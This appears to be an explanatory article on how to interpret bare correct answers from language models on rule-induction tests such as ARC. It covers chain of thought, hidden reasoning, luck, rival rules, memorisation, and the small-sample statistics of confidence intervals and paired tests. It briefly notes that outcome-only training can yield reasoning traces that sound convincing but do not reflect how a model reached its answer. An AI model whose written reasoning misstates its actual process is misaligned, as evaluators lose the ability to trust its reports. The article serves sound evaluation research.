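# Interpreting correct answers without explanations in rule-induction tests of language models

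## Rule-induction tasks and the ways an explanation can be missing

Rule induction means inferring a general rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1950s, and AI researchers now use it to test language models, the systems that produce text one small piece at a time. The solver gets no instructions beyond the examples, so it has to find the rule for itself. Here is a small puzzle of this kind:

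- [2, 9, 4] gives 9
- [1, 7, 3] gives 7
- What does [5, 8, 6] give?

The two solved lines are demonstrations, and the open question is the test item. The intended rule, meaning the one the designer had in mind, is "take the largest number", which makes the correct answer 8. If a language model replies with only "8", a grader marks the reply correct. But 8 is also the number in the middle of the list, so a solver that always copied the number in that position would have earned the same mark.

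Most published scores are sums of marks like this one. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the best-known rule-induction tests, concedes in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) that a benchmark usually shows only whether a model passed or failed. Its staff could investigate how two models had reached their scores because the models had left replays and reasoning traces, 160 of which the staff reviewed.

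### The main kinds of task

In labelled-object tasks, the solver has to work out what a made-up adjective such as "wudsy" means. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, adapted an earlier experiment in which people saw sets of one to five objects that varied in size, colour and shape, picked out the wudsy ones, and got feedback after each set. The hidden rule could be as simple as "blue" or as complex as "the only medium-sized object in its set". For the language models, the researchers described each object in words, such as "medium blue rectangle".

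The [2, 9, 4] puzzle belongs to the family of number and list functions. The solver sees inputs and outputs of a hidden function, such as sorting the list, dropping every number below five, or adding the first number to the last, and must produce the output for a new input. Because the designer can usually write the function in a line or two of code, a computer can generate as many new test items as an evaluator wants.

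A letter-string analogy is a question such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" The usual answer is ijl, which follows the rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". A solver who inferred the rule "replace the last letter with d" would answer ijd without breaking any instruction.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, uses coloured grids. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each task has two or more demonstration pairs, with a median of three. Each pair shows an input grid and an output grid of up to 30 by 30 cells, and every cell holds one of ten values. The solver has two attempts to produce the whole output grid for a new input, and needs only the sort of knowledge about objects, shapes and small numbers that children have before age four.

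ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the original set, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but has more complex tasks. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the static grid puzzles with small turn-based games that have no stated rules or goal, so the solver has to work them out by playing.

Models have scored near the maximum on all three ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* page, with entries up to 20 November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the harness, the software that sends the model each screen and returns its moves to the game. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports much lower scores for the same models under the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare providers on equal terms.

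| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, as listed by ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness (Faisal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% | 49.8% |

Even the scores in the lower column reflect rapid improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the two models whose traces ARC Prize's staff read in May 2026, had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. Smaller models still score much lower on the games than on the grids. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, has 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. On static puzzles, though, leading models now usually answer correctly, so an evaluator who wants to learn something from a correct answer has to ask how the model produced it.

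### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the network passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. This run is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass.

In the list puzzle, the answer "8" is normally a single token, so a model that replies at once has one forward pass after reading the question to settle on it. Any comparing or matching happens inside the model's layers and leaves no text behind. An answer with no reasoning text before it is called a no-CoT answer.

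CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. For the puzzle, it might read "9 is the largest of 2, 9 and 4; 7 is the largest of 1, 7 and 3; so take the largest of 5, 8 and 6." Each token takes another forward pass, which can draw on all the text so far. A chain of thought therefore gives the model more steps of computation and a place to keep intermediate results. As a by-product, it also gives the evaluator something to read.

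A reasoning model is a language model trained to routinely write out an intermediate reasoning trace that works through the task step by step. Raschka (2026), who gives this definition in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking "reasoning" to mean that the model thinks the way people do. He describes the training recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model, in which a program rewards only the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response. DeepSeek tried to use the trace as well but found that it did not help. The reward therefore favours traces that lead to correct answers, whether or not they accurately record how the model reached those answers.

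Users can often choose how much a reasoning model writes. By Raschka's count, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family comes in three sizes, each with roughly five or six effort settings that the user can select per request. The effort setting can change the score considerably. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports scores of 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, both under the standard harness.

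Switching reasoning off completely takes more care than reducing it. Some models have a setting for this. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the evaluator can insert an empty reasoning block before the answer so that the model replies directly. For an ordinary language model, asking for only the answer and cutting the output off after a few tokens may be enough. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page has a separate category, "Base LLMs", for general-purpose models that answer ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks in a single shot without extended reasoning.

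A model on a low reasoning setting can still reason before it answers. Chollet and colleagues mention an ARC-AGI-1 task on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons at greater length, used 138,000. Ninety-six tokens is a short paragraph, which is more than enough to write down "take the largest number" and check it against two demonstrations.

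### Four situations that look alike

An explanation can be missing in several ways, and someone who sees only the question and the reply "8" cannot tell which applies. The difference matters because it determines which checks an evaluator can run. An evaluator can always test for luck, memory and rival rules (other rules that fit all the demonstrations), because these tests need only the model's answers to well-chosen items. Other checks depend on what the model wrote and who can see it.

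The simplest possibility is that the model wrote no reasoning. For the list puzzle, this means it produced the answer in one forward pass and left no reasoning trace, even on the provider's computers. In ARC, an output grid can have up to 900 cells, and the model writes it token by token, so it can use earlier cells to work out later ones even without a chain of thought. In both cases, the evaluator has no reasoning text to examine, but can ask the model afterwards for its rule and test that rule or, with access to the parameters, look for signs of the rule inside the network.

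An explanation can also be missing because the model wrote out its reasoning, perhaps pages of it, but the provider withholds it or returns only a summary. ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that this hidden reasoning can matter. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter preserves what the foundation calls "opaque reasoning state" between requests, and it also compacts long conversations. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Compaction may explain some of the gain, but the retained reasoning probably contributed.

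When a provider withholds a model's reasoning, outsiders can still rerun the task at lower effort and, if the provider reports it, check the number of reasoning tokens. Testing whether the chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer requires the full trace, so only the provider or researchers with special access can do it. A summary is a poor substitute because it may omit or tidy up parts of the trace. Even the full trace can be hard to read. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of a game, which a reader would have to decipher.

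An explanation can also come after the answer. The model answers "8", the user asks why, and the model replies that it took the largest number. This explanation did not exist when the model wrote "8", so it cannot have contributed to that answer, and the model had to make it fit an answer already given. The explanation may still be right, just as a chess player can correctly say afterwards why a quick move was good. The evaluator now has a stated rule and can apply it to new lists to see how often the model's own answers agree with it.

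The last possibility is that the system is designed to do more of its work inside the network before each piece of output. An ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take per token, but a designer can let a network update the same internal state many times before it answers. The clearest example in the ARC literature is the Tiny Recursive Model, which is not a language model. The model, which won the 2025 ARC Prize award for best paper, holds a current answer and a separate internal state. As Chollet and colleagues describe it, the network updates the internal state several times, uses the result to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. This produces something like successive drafts, none of them in words. With 7 million parameters, very few by the standards of language models, it reaches 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8%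 on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC, another system in the same report, starts with a random network of 76,000 parameters, trains it on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes, and produces one answer. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, and any rule it finds is a set of numbers fitted to one puzzle. Systems like these have no trace to release. Researchers can only check the answers, measure how much the system can work out without written steps, and examine its internal states directly.

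These situations can overlap. A model may write a short visible trace, do most of the work without writing it out, and add a fuller explanation when a user asks.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a system in which the rule does exist outside the network. Several copies of a language model each write and test small programs that turn the input grids into the output grids. The system scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. For the list puzzle, such a program would be one line that returns the maximum of the list, and anyone could run it on [9, 1, 2]. The match between program and answer still needs checking, because another component inspects the solutions and revises candidate outputs. An answer that it has changed may no longer be what any of the programs would produce.

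### Two distinctions and four readings

Performance is the observed score, and competence is the general ability that the evaluator wants the score to measure. A score can overstate or understate competence. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case of understatement. GPT-5.6 Sol did about three times as well once the company retained the model's reasoning between moves and turned on compaction, with no change to the model's parameters. It then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Loo and colleagues similarly argue that people's mistakes in logic may come from interfering habits and biases, so the mistakes do not necessarily show that the logical ability is missing.

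A score can also be too high. A model that copies the middle number gets full marks on the list puzzle without understanding "largest". This is the main worry when a correct answer has no explanation, and a better harness does not resolve it.

The other two terms, faithfulness and plausibility, describe explanations. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a reader. "I took the largest number" is highly plausible because it is short, fits both demonstrations, and matches what the reader was already thinking. It is faithful only if some part of the network compared the numbers and picked the largest. A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but testing faithfulness requires experiments, such as altering the reasoning text to see whether the answer changes. Plausibility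 is also easier to achieve by accident, since a model trained on many worked solutions can reproduce the form of a good reason.

With these terms in hand, the bare "8" has four readings.

The model may have found the intended rule. If so, it would also give 9 for [9, 1, 2] and, apart from occasional mistakes, the largest number in any other list. People tend to assume this without noticing, because they solved the puzzle that way themselves.

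The solver may have used a rival rule, such as "take the middle number". This is still real induction, and the rule fits the demonstrations, but it is not the rule the designer was testing. Close agreement in behaviour does not rule this out. Loo and colleagues found that language models matched people's behaviour on the wudsy task at least as well as the best earlier models, which build rules from logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not". Yet the two kinds of model made qualitatively different predictions about which rules the solver infers.

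The model may have relied on memory. Its training data could have included the exact puzzle with its answer, or so many similar puzzles that the model recognises the type and hardly needs the demonstrations. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of such familiarity while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their prompt showed grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. They conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model's training, but say they cannot measure how much this helps or tell whether it was accidental or intentional. The episode makes it plausible that memory contributes to ARC scores, but knowing the colour code does not mean knowing the answers, so it does not show that any particular answer came from memory.

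The model may also have been lucky. Every output in the demonstrations is a number from the input list, so a model that had noticed only this could pick a number from [5, 8, 6] at random and would answer 8 one time in three.

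## Ruling out luck on a small set of puzzles

Luck is the easiest of the four readings to test. The evaluator compares the number of correct answers with the number expected from guessing. This takes several test items, since a guesser would answer 8 on the one list puzzle a third of the time. Evaluators often have few items, because people write most ARC-style tasks by hand and each task may have only one or two test inputs.

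### What a guesser would score

The guess rate is the share of items a solver would get right without using the demonstrations. Counting the options gives a first estimate. For [5, 8, 6], the estimate is one in three, or one in ten if the guesser knows only that the answer is a digit from 0 to 9.

To judge whether a correct answer could be luck, the evaluator should count the plausible answers, which may be far fewer than the format allows. A 3×3 grid in ten colours has 10⁹ possible fillings, so one exact match practically rules out a blind guess. But if a task asks for a 1×1 grid that gives the colour of the largest shape, and the test input contains three colours, a guess among them succeeds one time in three. A large output can be almost as easy to guess. If it repeats the input except for one cell, which takes one of three colours, a solver that copies the input and guesses that cell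 also succeeds one time in three.

Even a careful count assumes that a guesser is equally likely to pick any remaining option. Without demonstrations, a language model is likely to favour an answer that stands out, which may well be the largest number in a list. If a model picked that number 60% of the time without demonstrations, it would get at least four of five puzzles right 34% of the time. It is safer to measure the model's guess rate by testing it without demonstrations.

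The direct way to measure how often a model guesses correctly is to remove the examples and ask again. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) does this for classification tasks, comparing the label a model gives from the instructions alone with the label it gives after seeing examples. In the list puzzle, removing the examples also removes the hint that the answer is a single number from the list. The instructions then have to include that hint, or the model will answer in the wrong format and its guess rate will look too low.

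An evaluator can shuffle the demonstrations, pairing each input with another input's output, which keeps the format in place. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) does this with two models that take recorded speech as input. With shuffled labels, the models followed the required format as well as before and recognised emotions about as accurately, but their transcriptions became noticeably worse. So on the emotion task, the examples had mainly taught the models which labels to use.

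Shuffling can mislead when the answers are numbers. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) accepts it as a control for word tasks such as finding antonyms but rejects it for numerical functions. In the list puzzle, for example, a swap pairs [2, 9, 4] with 7 and [1, 7, 3] with 9, so neither output appears in its own list. A model might then look for an arithmetic rule and do worse than it would by guessing. A better control here is to replace each output with a random number from its own list, drawn again on every run, which preserves the format without teaching the rule.

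A stricter baseline makes shallow use of the demonstrations. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) gave language models sequences from randomly generated artificial languages and asked for the next symbol. The models of the time did worse than n-gram models, which only count what tends to follow the last few symbols. An evaluator who compared the language models only with random choice could have missed how well simple counting works.

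### From a guess rate to a probability

Suppose a model gets four of five list puzzles right, and each puzzle has three options. A guesser has a (1/3)⁴ × 2/3, or 2/243, chance of getting a particular four right and the fifth wrong. Any of the five puzzles could be the wrong one, so the chance of exactly four correct answers is 10/243. The evaluator adds the 1/243 chance of a perfect score, because that would also have counted as evidence of skill. The chance of guessing at least four correctly is therefore 11/243, or about 4.5%.

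In general, a solver with guess rate g gets at least k of n independent items right with probability

Σ C(n, j) gʲ (1 − g)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. For at least nine of ten at a guess rate of one third, this gives 21/59,049, or 0.04%.

Ten items also let the evaluator set a more lenient pass mark. A guesser gets seven or more right only 2.0% of the time, while a solver with a true success rate of 80% does so 88% of the time. On five puzzles, the same solver gets four or more right only 74% of the time, so the shorter test passes more guessers and fails more competent solvers. The evaluator has to choose the pass mark before seeing the score, because one chosen afterward tends to be just below whatever the model achieved.

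Extra attempts make lucky scores much more likely when there are few possible answers. Under ARC's two-attempt rule, two different guesses among three options include the right answer two times in three. A guesser then gets at least four of five puzzles right with probability 112/243, or 46%, and at least nine of ten with probability 10%. For the 3×3 grid, a second attempt only raises the chance of a correct guess from one in a billion to two in a billion.

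Choosing among models has a similar effect. If 20 models all guess independently, the chance that at least one gets four or more of five puzzles right is 1 − (232/243)²⁰, about 60%. An evaluator who reports only the best model can therefore easily mistake luck for skill. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of models, which leaves 0.25% for each. A perfect score on five puzzles has a 0.41% probability under guessing, so no score on a test that short could pass. Nine correct out of ten would pass easily. The same correction applies to prompts, effort settings and reruns if the evaluator tried several and kept the best.

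Chollet and colleagues count 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in the 2025 ARC Prize competition. If every entry had guessed at random on five three-option puzzles, about 62 would have gotten a perfect score. The contest avoided this problem by using 120 tasks, most of which require a whole grid as the answer. It also ranked entries on one hidden set during the competition and used another for the final scores. Evaluators can take the second precaution at any scale by picking the best model on one set of puzzles and testing it on new ones, where its odds of a perfect score by luck are those of a single model.

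The 60% figure depends on the models guessing independently, which they probably don't. Models with similar training data are likely to favour the same obvious answers. If so, they tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one gets lucky. But it also means that ten models answering 8 may be little better evidence than one model answering 8.

### Which success rates remain possible

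Besides testing one guess rate, an evaluator can calculate the range of true success rates consistent with a score. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives this range exactly, using the binomial formula. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a score this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which a score this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time. For five of five, the lower limit L solves L⁵ = 0.025, which gives 48%, so a perfect score on five puzzles is compatible with a solver that fails about half the time. For nine of ten, the lower limit is 55%.

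Most published error bars use the normal approximation, a shortcut that gives the range s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended intervals of this kind for language-model tests with large question sets in mind, and they work well enough there. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier finds 264 of 300 instances, and the approximation gives 84.3% to 91.7%, close to what better methods give.

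On a handful of puzzles the shortcut breaks down, for two reasons. A bell curve is symmetrical and has no limits, while success rates stop at 0% and 100%. The formula also estimates its own spread from the observed score, so a perfect score gives a spread of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, work out when the range will extend past 0% or 100%. By their condition, every possible score on five items gives a defective interval: zero and five have no width at all, and one to four run over an edge. (The CLT of the title is the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the bell curve for large samples.)

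The table compares 95% intervals from four methods, including two that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests.

| Score | Normal approximation | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 28% to 99.5% | 38% to 96% | 36% to 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 48% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 54% to 99.6% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 55% to 99.7% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |

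The Wilson interval also uses a bell-curve approximation, but it calculates the spread from each candidate rate instead of from the observed score. As a result, it never shrinks to zero width or extends below 0% or above 100%.

Simulations can show how often each method's interval contains the true rate, because the researcher sets that rate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested success rates from 2% to 98%. On 15 items, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 69% of the time with the normal approximation, 96% with Wilson and 99% with Clopper–Pearson. The normal approximation's shortfall shrinks slowly as items are added, and Bowyer and colleagues still found 92.5% on 100 items.

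Both works prefer Wilson to Clopper–Pearson, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too wide in practice. On very small sets, the choice of interval can determine whether a score rules out guessing. For four correct answers out of five, the Wilson interval starts at 38% and excludes a guess rate of one third, but the Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 28% and includes it. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid mistaking a guesser for a solver has reason to accept the wider interval, because it is guaranteed to miss the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. If the conclusion depends on the method, though, it is better to find more puzzles. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

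The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a description of how plausible each success rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With that prior, the updated distribution after the test is Beta(1 + correct, 1 + wrong), which any statistics package can compute. For four correct answers out of five, this is Beta(5, 2), and the middle 95% of it runs from 36% to 96%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. People often mistakenly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

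The earlier 4.5% is the chance of a score this high if the model guesses. Many readers will mistake it for the chance that the model guessed, but to calculate that, the evaluator has to compare guessing with an alternative. Exactly four of five has a probability of 10/243 under guessing and 1/6 if all success rates are equally plausible, so the score is about four times as likely under the alternative. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the probability of guessing is still about 20% after four of five, and about 2% after five of five. These numbers depend on the prior. An evaluator who has seen the same model solve thousands of similar puzzles could reasonably start with a very low probability of guessing.

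### Comparing two solvers on the same puzzles

An evaluator often wants to know whether one model beats another, or whether a model does better with demonstrations than without. If both sets of answers come from the same puzzles, the evaluator can compare them puzzle by puzzle. Only the puzzles where one answer is right and the other is wrong count, because the rest favour neither side. If the two sides are equally good, each of these puzzles is equally likely to favour either one.

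Suppose model A solves 95 of 100 puzzles and model B solves 90, all of which A also solves. The models then disagree on five puzzles, all in A's favour. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, the probability of all five favouring A would be 1/32. Since B could have been the winner, the evaluator doubles this to get a two-sided p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06. Comparing the totals as if they came from separate sets of puzzles would give about 0.18. Pairing the results by puzzle helps because it removes the effect of differences in puzzle difficulty, which both models share. Miller calls this gain "free" because it needs no extra questions.

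Five unanimous disagreements thus narrowly miss the conventional 0.05 threshold, while six would give a p-value of 0.03. Adding one disagreement the other way to the five raises the p-value to 0.22. Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test, a less cautious version that counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. It gives a p-value of 0.03 for the five unanimous disagreements. With so little evidence, it is more honest to report the five disagreements themselves than only which side of 0.05 they fell on.

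Comparing every pair among twenty models takes 190 tests. At a 5% threshold, about nine or ten of these would show a difference by chance, even if all the models were equally good and the test were exact. For sets of fewer than 30 items, Arawjo suggests Shaffer's procedure, which raises the p-values to account for the number of pairs that could still be equal.

The paired test works well with the guess-rate control. The evaluator runs the model on each puzzle twice, once with the real demonstrations and once with random ones, and counts the puzzles the model solves in only one version. The evaluator doesn't have to assume a guess rate of one third, and a preference for obvious answers affects both versions equally.

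### Repeated runs and puzzles that share a rule

All the calculations so far treat each item as independent evidence. Running five puzzles 20 times each produces 100 answers, but those answers aren't independent because they come from only five puzzles.

A score varies with which puzzles happen to be in the test and how the model happens to answer each one. Miller shows that rerunning the test reduces only the variation from the model's answers. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly, answering every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. Reruns can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions and shrinks only with more questions.

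No-CoT answers may not need reruns. If the answer is one token, the evaluator can read off the probability the model assigned to "8" and use that as the score for the puzzle. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, makes answers more repeatable but hides the model's uncertainty. At temperature zero, a model that would have answered 8 in 60% of runs does so every time. Evaluators also can't always change the setting. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) used a temperature of 1.0 throughout its tests on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept, because two of the providers allowed no other value.

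It is also hard to tell from a few runs what a model could do in many. A model that fails a puzzle three times may have no chance of solving it, or it may have a 20% chance per run, in which case three failures are about as likely as not. Ye (2026) proves more generally, in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures*, that a few runs per problem allow an evaluator to put a lower limit on the share of problems the model would solve given many more attempts, but no useful upper limit.

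Different puzzles can also overlap as evidence if they share a rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 ARC-style tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test items that follow the same rule. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the items right. If every item had been an independent draw with that chance of success, the model would have got all ten right on about 1% of the tasks and all ten wrong on almost none. It actually got all ten right on 23% and all ten wrong on about 7%. Success on one item therefore makes success on the next item of the same task more likely, so the second item adds less information than the first. Mondorf and colleagues instead emphasize that the model got at least one item right on 93% of the tasks but usually failed to complete the set.

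This overlap can make test scores much less precise. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

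A textbook formula gives a rough correction. With m items per rule, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar the results on items from the same rule are, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the mathematics templates. Ten variants per template give a factor of 7.7, so the 100 problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Results on coding tasks from the same software project were much less similar, with ρ around 0.04. For puzzles that share a rule, ρ is probably closer to the value for the templates, but the evaluator should estimate it from earlier results where possible. A test with only one rule can't show how much scores differ between rules.

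Ten items that all follow "take the largest number" are a fair sample for testing whether the model can apply this rule to new lists, but they count as only one example for testing whether it can infer rules.

The guessing calculation can also be wrong if guesses on different puzzles are not independent. A solver might ignore the demonstrations, pick one of the three positions at random, and copy the number in that position on every puzzle. If the largest number is always in the middle, this solver has a one in three chance of getting all five right. The binomial formula gives 1/243 because it assumes an independent guess on each puzzle. Varying the position of the largest number across puzzles prevents this solver from getting all five right.

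When the largest number is always in the middle position, a solver that follows the rival rule "take the middle number" also scores five of five. An evaluator would be right to conclude that it wasn't guessing, but the score doesn't show which rule it followed. More puzzles of the same kind would only make the score look more secure, whereas [9, 1, 2] would distinguish the two rules, because the solver would answer 1 instead of 9. The number of such puzzles an evaluator needs depends on which rival rules still fit, not on the guess rate.

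## Ruling out a wrong rule or a remembered answer

A model that scores well above the guess rate may still have used a rule other than the intended one or remembered the puzzle. In the list puzzle, [2, 9, 4] gives 9 and [1, 7, 3] gives 7. At least four simple rules fit both demonstrations and give 8 for [5, 8, 6]. The table shows what these rules give for three other lists.

| Rule | [5, 8, 6] | [8, 1, 5] | [3, 2, 5] | [7, 2, 9] |
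|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the largest number | 8 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Take the second item | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Take the number above six | 8 | 8 | no answer | 7 or 9 |
| Take the number after the smallest | 8 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The list [8, 1, 5] separates "take the largest number" from "take the second item", because the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 1. "Take the number above six" also gives 8, but it gives no answer for [3, 2, 5], where the largest number is 5. Answering 8 and then 5 therefore fits "take the largest number" but neither of the other two rules.

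The evidence against "take the number above six" is the weaker of the two. A solver whose rule gives no answer might pick a number at random, and it would pick 5 one time in three. With three lists that have no number above six, the chance of guessing correctly on all of them would be one in 27. The solver might also choose the largest number whenever its rule gives no answer. Its answers would then differ from those of the intended rule only on lists with more than one number above six, such as [7, 2, 9].

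"Take the number after the smallest" gives the same answers as the intended rule on both [3, 2, 5] and [7, 2, 9], so an evaluator who chose those lists to rule out other rival rules would miss it. The list [8, 1, 5] happens to rule it out. The original test item, [5, 8, 6], also rules out some rivals. For example, "Add the first and last numbers, then add 3" fits both demonstrations but gives 14 on the test item.

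### More rules than anyone can test

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1983) argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, first published in 1955, that past observations always fit many conflicting regularities. His example uses the invented word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examined it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody examined it before then. Until t, every emerald that people have examined is both green and grue, so their observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two statements disagree about every emerald that people first examine later.

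A list version of grue is "take the largest number, unless the list starts with 6, in which case take the smallest". It agrees with the intended rule on every list so far. There are 720 lists of three different digits, and the demonstrations give the answer for only two. If the answer is always a number from the list, each of the other 718 lists has three possible answers, so 3⁷¹⁸ rules, a number with 343 digits, fit the demonstrations. Each new test item eliminates two thirds of the remaining rules, so the evaluator would have to test all 718 remaining lists to get down to one.

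Goodman's solution is that valid predictions follow the regularities people have described and relied on in the past. People have long made predictions with "green" and never with "grue". These shared habits help explain why puzzle designers and solvers usually agree about the answer. A language model trained on human text has probably picked up many of them, but an evaluator can't assume this when testing which rule the model inferred.

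Even if a model answered every question correctly, we couldn't tell from the answers alone what method it used. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, so a large team could in principle write down all those in which one party's replies are sensible and store them in the machine. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints its next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking in advance.

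A machine could solve the list puzzle by looking up answers in a table of only 720 rows, one for each list of three different digits. Its answers would match the rule "take the largest number" on every list, even though it never compared any numbers.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the machine's lack of intelligence should be judged from its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. An evaluator who can choose the questions has some reason to agree, since the 720-row table fails on any list of four numbers. Block's answer to a longer test is a longer table. That works in principle, but a table for lists of ten numbers below 1,000 would need 10³⁰ rows. No computer can store nearly that many, so a model that handles such lists reliably must be computing something rather than looking up every answer.

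Test items still can't distinguish between computations that always give the same answer. To find the largest number in a list, one solver might sort the list and take the last number, while another reads from left to right and remembers the largest number so far. Telling them apart requires examining their internal workings, but for most purposes the difference doesn't matter, because both follow the intended rule. The realistic worry is a model that has memorized the answers to some well-known puzzles and uses a weaker rule for the rest.

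### What separating items can settle

Goodman's argument still allows hypotheses to be ruled out. In his terms, a counterexample "violates" a hypothesis, and a violated hypothesis is false however many cases support it. If a model answers 8 to [8, 1, 5], then either the hypothesis that it always takes the second item is false or the model made a slip, even if many other rules remain possible.

So an evaluator can reject any rival rule that someone can name and that predicts a different answer. Contrived rivals like "unless the list starts with 6" deserve a low probability because nothing in the demonstrations suggests the exception, but they shouldn't be ignored, since a rule that looks odd to a person may be simple for a network. If the model answers a good set of separating items correctly, the evaluator can say that it behaves as if it follows the intended rule on the kinds of list tested.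 That claim is weaker than saying the model has the rule, but much stronger than a single answer of 8 would justify.

The choice of items matters because people tend to test an idea with cases they expect to fit it. In an experiment from 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. Many suspected a rule such as "numbers that go up by two" and proposed sets like 8, 10, 12. Wason's rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", so all of these sets fitted and none revealed the mistake. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have revealed it. Only about one participant in five named the correct rule at the first attempt.

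An evaluator who believes that a model takes the largest number can make the same mistake by testing the model on [3, 9, 5] and [2, 8, 4]. All four rules in the table give 9 and 8 for these lists. The model's correct answers would make the evaluator more confident without giving any reason to prefer the intended rule to the other three.

### How many items it takes

Random items offer some protection because the evaluator's expectations don't affect which ones are chosen. If a rival rule agrees with the intended rule on a share a of all inputs, the chance that it gives the intended answer on all of m random items is aᵐ. For a rival that agrees on 80% of inputs, this chance is 5.5% after 13 items and 4.4% after 14.

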